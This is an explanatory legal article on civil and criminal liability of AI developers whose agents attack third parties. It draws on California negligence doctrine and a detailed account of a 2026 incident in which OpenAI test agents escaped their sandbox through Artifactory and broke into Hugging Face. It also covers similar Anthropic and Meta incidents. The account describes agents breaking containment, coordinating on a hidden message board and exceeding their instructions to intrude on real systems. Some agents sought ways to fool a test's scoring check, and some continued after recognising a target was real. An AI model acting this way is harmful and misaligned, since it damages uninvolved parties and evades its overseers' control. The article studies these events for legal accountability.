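# Negligence and criminal liability of AI developers who know their systems can attack third parties

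## What do negligence, recklessness and notice mean?

The liability of AI developers for attacks by AI agents on third parties is unsettled in both civil and criminal law. A developer here is a company that builds and tests AI models. A third party is a person or organisation that has no contract with the developer and whose computer systems an agent attacks. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take many steps on computers without a person directing each one. Autonomous cyber-offence capability is an agent's ability to find a weakness in a computer system, exploit it and move on to further systems. At least one agent has shown this capability outside the laboratory. *AI liability enters the real world*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that an agent under test had left its sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to isolate it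 from the outside world) and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided what a developer owes the victim of an attack by its AI system. Lawyers therefore have to reason from general rules, many of them older than computers, and in the United States those rules vary from state to state. California's rules matter most because OpenAI and several of its rivals have their headquarters there.

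### Civil claims and prosecutions

In a civil claim, the victim sues, usually for money to compensate for a loss and sometimes for a court order requiring the defendant to do something or stop doing it. In a prosecution, the state seeks punishment, such as a fine or imprisonment. One attack can lead to both, and the outcomes can differ because the standards of proof are different.

The ordinary civil standard of proof in California, under Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 115*, is a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claimant must show that the facts are more likely than not. English lawyers call this the balance of probabilities. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A juror who thinks it 60 per cent likely that a developer knew of a hole in its sandbox should therefore find that the developer knew if the trial is civil, but acquit if the trial is criminal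 and the crime requires that knowledge. The Open University's *Different levels of proof* explains the higher standard by the power of the state and the liberty of the individual defendant. That reasoning applies less well to a wealthy AI company, but the same criminal standard protects it.

"Clear and convincing" proof, which California requires for punitive damages, among other things, is a standard between these two. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 201. Highly Probable* (2025), a model instruction for judges to read to civil juries, requires jurors to find the fact "highly probable". Appeal courts have disagreed about how high this standard is. In 2013, one refused to add the phrase "no substantial doubt" to the instruction because it thought the phrase came too close to the criminal standard. In 2018, another described clear and convincing proof as evidence that leaves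 "no substantial doubt".

### The elements of negligence

A third party's most obvious claim is negligence, which is part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and does not require a contract. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage.

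A claimant in negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (2001) illustrates all four. Richard Ortega slipped on a puddle of milk at a Kmart in Torrance, California, and tore ligaments in his knee. A shop has a duty to take reasonable care to keep its floors safe, though it is not liable for every fall. The breach was Kmart's failure to take that care. Kmart kept no written inspection records, and its managers could not say whether anyone had checked the aisle that day. Causation was the link between that failure and the fall. The damage was the knee injury, for which the jury awarded $47,200.

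To establish causation, the breach must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) explains as more than a remote or trivial factor. It need not be the only cause, but if the same harm would have happened without the breach, the breach is ordinarily not a substantial factor.

The judge decides whether a duty exists, which is a question of law, and the jury normally decides breach and causation. Both consider foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have anticipated this general kind of harm, but at different levels of detail. According to the cases collected in the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the judge considers the whole category of careless conduct and the kind of harm it tends to produce, while the jury considers the particular defendant and injury. For example, a judge might ask whether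 careless testing of hacking agents is likely enough to lead to break-ins at other companies, and a jury might ask whether this developer, given its test results, should have expected a break-in like the one that occurred.

### Actual and constructive notice

Ortega's case reached the state's highest court because he could not show how long the milk had been on the floor. A shop is liable for such a hazard only if it had notice of it in time to act. Counsel Stack's *California Civil Code § 18* divides notice into two kinds. Actual notice is "express information of a fact", such as when an employee sees the puddle or a customer reports it. Constructive notice is notice that the law imputes to someone who lacked that information but would have had it after looking with reasonable care.

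Nobody could prove that Kmart had actual notice of the milk. Its former manager testified that an employee usually walked the aisle every 15 to 30 minutes, but admitted that the milk could have been there for two hours. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could infer constructive notice from the lack of a timely inspection. Kmart objected that this allowed a claimant to win without proving causation, because a customer might have dropped the milk a minute before the fall, too late for even a careful shop to find it. The court left that possibility for the jury to weigh. It added that an owner who inspects reasonably commits no breach, even if somebody falls.

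Under *California Civil Code § 19* (FindLaw), a person who has actual notice of circumstances that would make a prudent person inquire also has constructive notice of whatever the inquiry might have revealed. Suppose a developer's logs show an agent probing network addresses outside its sandbox, and nobody investigates. The developer has actual notice of the probing. If an hour of checking would have revealed the vulnerability that the agent later uses to escape, there is a good argument that the developer also has constructive notice of the vulnerability.

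It is uncertain how far the shop cases carry over to software. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1011. Constructive Notice Regarding Dangerous Conditions on Property* (2024) leaves each judge to decide whether the inference from a missed inspection applies even to other types of property, and a model under test is further from a shop than those are. In the shop cases, courts also charge a company with notice of a dangerous condition where the evidence suggests that its own employees created it. If courts extended that rule to software, it would hurt developers badly, because their own staff usually build the sandbox, whereas anyone might have spilled the milk in the Kmart case.

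### The ladder of fault

Negligence is the lowest level of fault, followed by gross negligence, recklessness, knowledge and intent. The harm may be the same at every level. Gross negligence is a greater departure from proper care than negligence, and the levels above it depend on the defendant's state of mind.

The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025) defines gross negligence as the lack of any care or "an extreme departure" from what a careful person would do. Most courts treat it as a more severe degree of ordinary negligence. California has no separate claim for it unless a statute creates one, and it often comes up because someone has signed a waiver. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a form releasing it from liability for negligence. The California Supreme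 Court held that the form could not excuse gross negligence. A third party attacked by an AI agent has signed no waiver, so the distinction will seldom matter for that reason, but the waiver cases still give some idea of what counts as gross negligence. Failing to guard against a danger or to warn of it typically does not, but actively concealing a known risk or departing in an extreme way from an industry standard can.

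The clearest definitions of the more serious levels of fault are in section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, published the Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. It has no force until a state enacts it, but many states have borrowed from it. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for instance, has the same four states of mind. A law review article, *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), identifies these provisions as the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law.

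UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* defines recklessness and negligence in nearly the same words. Both involve a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and a gross deviation from proper conduct, but a reckless person "consciously disregards" the risk, while a negligent person "should be aware" of it and is not. A shop manager who sees spilled milk, realises that someone may well slip, and goes to lunch has consciously disregarded a risk, while a manager who never looks at the floor has not, even if that is a bad habit.

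Criminal negligence is harder to prove than civil negligence. An ordinary lapse is enough for damages, but the Code requires a gross deviation, which is close to gross negligence. When a statute does not name the state of mind for an offence, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a person who simply failed to notice the risk is not guilty.

Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable, not just that the defendant was aware of it. Under the Code, a jury weighs the nature and purpose of the defendant's conduct. A developer might argue that it knew an agent could escape from a hacking test but ran the test anyway because testing is how anyone finds out what a model can do. That is a reasonable argument for running the test, but a much weaker one for running it in an insecure sandbox when a better one was available.

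Knowledge, the next level up, has a different meaning for facts than for results. A person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. He knows that a result will follow only if he is aware that it is "practically certain". So a developer whose engineers report that the sandbox very probably has a hole may know of the hole, in the Code's sense, without knowing that a break-in will follow. Purpose, the Code's word for intent, is the highest level and requires that the person's "conscious object" be to bring about the result. Proof of a higher state of mind also satisfies any lower requirement, so a prosecutor who can prove knowledge does not have to prove recklessness separately.

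California has not adopted the Code, and its civil courts use "reckless" more loosely. In a footnote to the summer-camp case, the California Supreme Court described a reckless person as one who "knows or should know" that harm is highly probable. This definition requires less awareness than the Code's but a greater likelihood of harm. According to the same footnote, some other states treat gross negligence and recklessness as the same. The word "reckless" can therefore have different meanings in a civil complaint and a criminal indictment against a developer.

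California does require awareness for the gravest crimes. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for AI, describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, who walked two large dogs unmuzzled through her apartment building after repeated warnings and some 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. The dogs killed a neighbour. The state's supreme court held that Knoller could be guilty of murder on this basis only if she was aware that she was endangering someone's life. The earlier warnings were relevant as evidence of that awareness.

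### Attacks nobody ordered, and attacks a user ordered

A developer's AI system can attack someone without being told to, or because a user directs it to. Van der Merwe and colleagues give examples of both. In one, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads around the world. In another, a user asks a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. Neither the researchers nor the user wanted these attacks. In the last example, a criminal deliberately uses a model to build a worm that he could not have built without it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a careless developer is plausibly liable in all three cases.

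But when a criminal uses the system, the developer gains the argument that somebody else chose to do the harm. Courts call such a choice an intervening cause. They now tend to let it defeat a claim only when the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have themselves warned of misuse. But courts in some states have protected gun manufacturers even against claims over foreseeable shootings, and they could do the same for AI developers. California also has a general rule that a defendant need not protect people from the conduct of others unless a special relationship exists.

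When an agent attacks unprompted, there is no user to blame for ordering the attack. The agent itself cannot be the defendant either, at least in England. Penningtons Manches Cooper reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, considers AI systems to have no legal personality there. The developer is more likely to argue that it did not expect the attack. Just Security accepts that the unpredictability of these models arguably shields their developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge. But that argument gets weaker each time the developer sees an agent do something similar in a test.

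To convict a developer of aiding a user's crime, a prosecutor generally has to prove that the developer acted with the purpose of helping the crime succeed, not just that it knew some customers would misuse its product. A developer that sells a capable hacking model to anyone, without caring how it is used, may well be negligent without being an accomplice to its customers' crimes.

English lawyers have so far concentrated on unintended harm. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only "non-deliberate" harms, so a user's planned attack seems to fall outside its main subject. The statement is not law, though English judges have adopted earlier ones. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, it concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually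 be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

Some real events are hard to classify as either misuse or autonomous attacks. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was pursuing an objective its testers had set in a test of hacking ability, but the intrusion was an autonomous attack because no person directed the agent to attack that company. The distinction also affects what a developer has to know before anyone can call it careless. If the danger is misuse, a test result showing that the model can break into well-defended systems is most of the notice a developer needs, since there are clearly people who would like to use it that way. The same result gives less notice of the risk of an unprompted attack, so a claimant would also want evidence that the agent was prone to exceed its instructions or that the sandbox was prone to fail.

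## What happened in the Hugging Face attack?

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had evidence that its agents exceeded their instructions and that its sandbox could fail. By late May 2026, agents had got out onto the internet, and some OpenAI staff had seen signs of it. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to store and share AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

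Most of the record comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on 21 July and added to it on 28 and 29 July. It gave a far fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a 38-page technical report. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the findings of an outside investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. California has sued OpenAI, and its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out allegations that the state has yet to prove.

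### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products and relied on the sandbox to contain the agents. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own network. In both May and July, the agents escaped by exploiting flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

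Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its filters on.

### May and June

The first serious attempt to get out that OpenAI describes came on 8 May, during training rather than in a hacking test. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to get to them by breaking through Artifactory. On 12 May another agent, missing a different file, left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI does not identify anyone who noticed these events at the time.

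On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI says that around that time "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI reports no earlier sighting by staff. It does not name the team or say whom the team told in either of its August publications.

On 26 May, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, agents with limited web access in a separate OpenAI research project found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. They used the credentials to create a repository on the platform and run a small relay program there. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, and it does not say that any employee noticed.

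OpenAI's list of key events is slightly inconsistent about the date of the first escape. The entries for 26 May and 4 June both seem to describe the first time agents used Artifactory to reach an outside destination of their choice. Both dates are more than a month before the attack, so the discrepancy matters little.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to an agent scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. This account comes from OpenAI itself. Of all the early sightings, this one is probably the most awkward for the company, because the people who saw the behaviour were responsible for responding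 to it.

### The shutdown and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and it stopped working. On 5 July OpenAI's incident responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had a rebuilt version running with the known route to administrator rights blocked, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day. The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

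Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not name the person who approved the restart. It says that the existence of the message board, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for handling the 5 July incident. That statement covers only those leaders, and both the team in late May and the responders on 27 June had seen an agent using the board. Whether the law treats what they saw as the company's own knowledge is a separate question.

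According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the restart, many of which ran for days. The earliest agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI puts the first renewed contact with the internet at six minutes past midnight, so the repaired barrier may have held for only a few hours.

### The intrusion

On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks set up a new message board in the rebuilt Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

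On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, which gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal has said that its own platform was not compromised. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose secret credentials. Another agent repeated this and posted the method on the board, and hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon one agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part, though some only briefly.

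A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes the written reasoning of one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and declined to help. Another noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's server clusters and copied some private data. A large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at around 01:30 on 12 July, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI describes no alert during the attack, and the next alert it reports came on 19 July.

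The attack did not help the agents in the test. Many of them had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check how they got each flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent that already had a flag could have passed by submitting it.

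Some of the tasks were also impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says agents that worked longer on hard tasks were more likely to use forbidden methods.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the attack, and the notice does not mention OpenAI.

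OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, and that day they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack the next day.

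California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's own alert came before that conversation, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI did not know its own agents were behind the break-in until days after it had ended, which hurts OpenAI more than the dispute over who informed whom.

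### How the July and August accounts differ

In its July notice, OpenAI described a single escape. It said its models had spent a great deal of computing effort during the test looking for a way onto the internet and had found a previously unknown flaw. The August reports show that agents had already reached the internet through the same service in late May, and that the July escape came after a repair. Someone who read only the July notice would have thought the escape was the first.

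The July notice can still be accurate about the events of July. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and its investigators may not yet have traced the events of May. The notice's omission of the 5 July shutdown is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI's own responders had carried out the shutdown only 16 days before the notice.

California alleges in its complaint that the attack lasted about two and a half days, while other accounts give four and a half. Both figures come from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates to 27 July. In the extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face counts roughly two and a half days "inside our infrastructure", but the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, nearly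 four and a half days. The longer period seems to include the agents' preparations from outside. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of secrets from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on 11 July, which fits this reading. The two companies' accounts are not wholly independent, however, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline (Fortune, 2026).

### What the outside investigators could check

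The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are probably sound. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that these cover more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. When they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, they found few gaps.

The investigators' account of how and why the agents acted is less certain. Three people had six days on OpenAI's premises to study transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents reading the transcripts made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that some had lied. The investigators also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had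 restricted access to it. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, although all the fakes they found were small tests.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000. They also admit that, while drafting, they were aware of not wanting to deter other companies from inviting investigators.

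Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, objected that the company that built the model chose its investigators and decided what they saw. For liability, the choice of dates matters most. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the sightings of late May, 27 June and 5 July depend on OpenAI's own account, with one partial exception. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May, but this does not show when the researchers found out.

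A company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, so the sightings are believable. Its statement about what its leaders did not realise most needs testing, because it helps the company.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since begun moving high-risk work into more strongly isolated sandboxes with two separate layers of network control. It also requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI temporarily paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, and on 26 August it was still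 holding back its largest planned run.

Before the attack, OpenAI already used monitors of this kind on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it knew about the incident.

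OpenAI also conceded that it had missed warnings. It wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it used "could" instead of "should". A claimant would presumably rely on the wording in the summary.

### Other developers' disclosures

After OpenAI's notice of 21 July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes intrusions into three organisations during six runs. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, which left the test machines with internet access although Claude had been told in its instructions that they had none.

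In four runs, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, accessed several hundred rows of its data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model took and used. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

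Anthropic regards these intrusions as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, since its agents used an open path and mostly mistook what they found for part of the exercise. That is fair to the models, but it leaves the company open to criticism, because checking the internet connection before a test is a simple precaution and Anthropic accepts that it would have helped. The earliest intrusions, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected anything.

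Meta's case became public on 5 August, a day after the company launched its first coding agent (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026). Meta said that an error by its testing partner had given a model unintended internet access and that the model had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). The partner was again Irregular, and in a statement carried by the Shepparton News, Meta said that its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service.

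In a letter to Meta that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) grouped the developers' cases as attacks by models on live systems "without specific tasking direction". That description fits the Hugging Face attack well enough, but it fits Anthropic's cases less well, because Anthropic had told its models to break into a target and they picked the wrong one.

### Later disclosures about OpenAI

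AAP reported in early August that a configuration error by Irregular had also let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet. The same report covered unapproved actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI said its agents had used the internet in ways their instructions forbade.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks and into non-public parts of the government's Medicare statistics service, where it also wrote files to an internal server. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, not taking a hacking test. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, dates the incident to 18 June. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information, and OpenAI notified the government. California's complaint mentions attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health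 information", which may refer to this incident. If so, the complaint's description is more alarming than the one Australian officials gave.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. This seems much less serious. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, the agents read public information, and OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised the SEC's systems.

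The largest figure comes from the California Attorney General, who alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count may include agents that left their sandbox but didn't touch anyone else's computer. On 28 July, OpenAI reported "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials on other companies' services, but that is a narrower category and its review was still under way. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the full set of incidents. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how many of them affected third parties' systems.

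## Does a developer owe a duty of care to strangers?

A company whose servers an AI agent has attacked cannot win a negligence claim against the developer unless the developer owed it a duty of care. If the judge finds no duty, the claim ends before a jury hears about missed alerts or weak sandboxes. Most victims have no contract with the developer to sue under instead. Hugging Face may be an exception, because OpenAI was one of its customers, but the business whose application the agents took over on Modal probably had no dealings with OpenAI.

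A California court would probably find a duty of care if an agent attacked someone during the developer's own tests, because the developer is running the agent. It is much less clear that a developer owes a duty to people its users choose to attack.

### Creating a risk or failing to prevent one

American courts start from a distinction in the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the common law that judges often follow but need not. Under section 7, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. Under section 37, a person who did not create the risk ordinarily has no duty to protect anyone from it. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning may therefore walk on, and a developer that noticed a rival's agent attacking a hospital would not be negligent if it did nothing.

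Under the Institute's commentary on section 37, the test is whether the defendant's conduct as a whole created the danger. A driver who fails to brake has merely failed to do something, but owes care to everyone on the road because the driving created the risk. A developer might still compare itself to the passer-by, arguing that it attacked nobody and only failed to contain agents that attacked on their own. But there would have been no attacks to contain if OpenAI had not trained a model to be highly persistent, run it without filters, given it tools and told it to break into software.

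The developer has a better argument in the agents' independence, because nobody told them to attack Hugging Face and people ordinarily have no duty to control what others do. But that rule is about people and organisations that a victim can sue, and an agent is neither. An agent's lack of legal status also hurts claimants. Vicarious liability makes an employer automatically liable for many of its employees' wrongs, but Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that in England it cannot make a company liable for the acts of an AI system. The claimant therefore has to show that the developer itself was careless.

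Under section 39 of the Restatement, a person whose conduct creates a continuing risk must take reasonable care to prevent or limit the harm, even if the original conduct was blameless. Suppose an agent escapes from a good sandbox through a flaw that nobody could have found. Once the developer learns of the escape, it would have to respond, perhaps by stopping the run and warning the owners of any systems the agent had reached.

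Releasing a model can also create a risk. If a developer sells an agent that tends to hack into computer systems while carrying out innocent instructions, it is much like a carmaker that sells cars with bad brakes.

Under the Restatement, a developer could argue against a duty of care in two ways. First, Section 7 covers physical harm, meaning injury to people, land or tangible property, and copied data does not fit that definition well. Second, a court may deny or limit the duty for a class of cases when a clear principle or policy justifies it. In California, a developer would have to make that policy argument under a more detailed test.

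### California's test

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property or person. A developer therefore owes this duty unless it persuades the court to make an exception.

In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap handle that his host knew about and had not mentioned. The California Supreme Court let his claim go ahead and listed seven factors for judges to weigh before excusing a defendant from the ordinary duty of care. Judges weigh these factors for a category of conduct, so the outcome depends heavily on how they define the category. "Developing AI" is so broad that almost any judge would hesitate to impose a duty, while "testing hacking agents in a bad sandbox" assumes the carelessness that the claimant has to prove. A fair description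 might be "testing attack-capable agents on machines from which they could reach other people's machines".

Foreseeability of harm is the first factor on the court's list, and it supports a duty here. Developers measure hacking ability because it can do damage, and they build sandboxes because an agent might otherwise reach someone else's computer. The warnings that a particular developer received matter more to breach and the level of fault than to whether a duty exists.

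The certainty that the claimant suffered an injury varies by victim. Hugging Face can point to the servers that agents entered and the private data they copied. Most of the targets Anthropic's research model scanned would struggle to identify any injury.

A court would also consider how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury. OpenAI could argue that its agents made thousands of decisions between the start of the test and the break-in. However, in *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the California Supreme Court found a close enough connection between a company's use of asbestos and the illness of workers' relatives, who had breathed in fibres from the workers' clothes. Those fibres reached the relatives through the ordinary movements of other people, whereas no outsider's decision came between the test and the harm in the Hugging Face attack.

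In assessing moral blame, the court in *Kesner* gave weight to the defendants' greater control over the risk and the relative powerlessness of the people exposed to it. Hugging Face is a capable technology company and not powerless in general, but it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and did not know about them. OpenAI would answer that it was trying to measure a danger, which is not a blameworthy motive. This factor probably favours the claimant only slightly unless there is evidence that the developer ignored what its staff had seen.

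A duty would also serve the policy of preventing future harm, because the company that can redesign the sandbox would bear the cost of escapes. A developer could again reply that the tests themselves prevent harm by showing what a model can do before its public release.

The court explained in *Kesner* that the burden on the defendant is mainly the cost of taking care, not the cost of compensating people harmed by a failure to take it. OpenAI's move to sandboxes with two layers of network control suggests that a company of its size could afford better isolation. The same precautions might be too expensive for a small start-up. A court must also consider the consequences for the community, which are harder to judge because a developer that finds testing too risky may release models it understands less well.

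The last factor is insurance. Many businesses insure against being hacked, but a developer may not be able to buy affordable cover for hacking by its own agents. Insurance alone is unlikely to decide whether the developer owes a duty of care.

These factors favour a duty on balance, but the California Supreme Court has sometimes refused to impose one even where the harm was foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman alleged that her husband had caught COVID-19 at work through his employer's carelessness and had infected her. The court accepted that employers could foresee this but found no duty to employees' households, largely because of the number of possible claims and the burden on employers and the courts. Developers would rely heavily on that decision. The asbestos case seems a closer match, though, because only a small number of companies run agents capable of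 these attacks, and they do so by choice, whereas nearly every employer in the state had staff who might catch the virus.

### When a user orders the attack

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), young athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's national body and the United States Olympic Committee. The California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who say a defendant should have protected them from another person's wrongdoing must first show a special relationship or some other recognised source of a duty to protect. If they do, the judge then considers the *Rowland* factors, which can limit such a duty but cannot create one. The claim against the national body, which could control the coach, went ahead, but the claim against the Olympic Committee failed.

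A company attacked by a developer's customer would therefore prefer to argue that the developer helped create the danger. Lawyers call this negligent enabling. Under section 19 of the Restatement, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else to do wrong. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) supports such claims in California. A radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles, and two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station was liable because its contest had created the risk, even though it had not told anyone to drive dangerously.

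Whether a duty exists also depends on how dangerous the tool is. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the court held that a driver who left the key in an unlocked car owed no duty to a man whom a thief later injured with it. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court found a duty where a contractor had left a bulldozer unlocked overnight. Some young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and abandoned it, and it ran through a house. An ordinary chatbot resembles the car, because most of its users mean no harm and the harm that others can do with it is familiar. A model that can break into well-defended systems is closer to the bulldozer if it is offered to anyone without filters.

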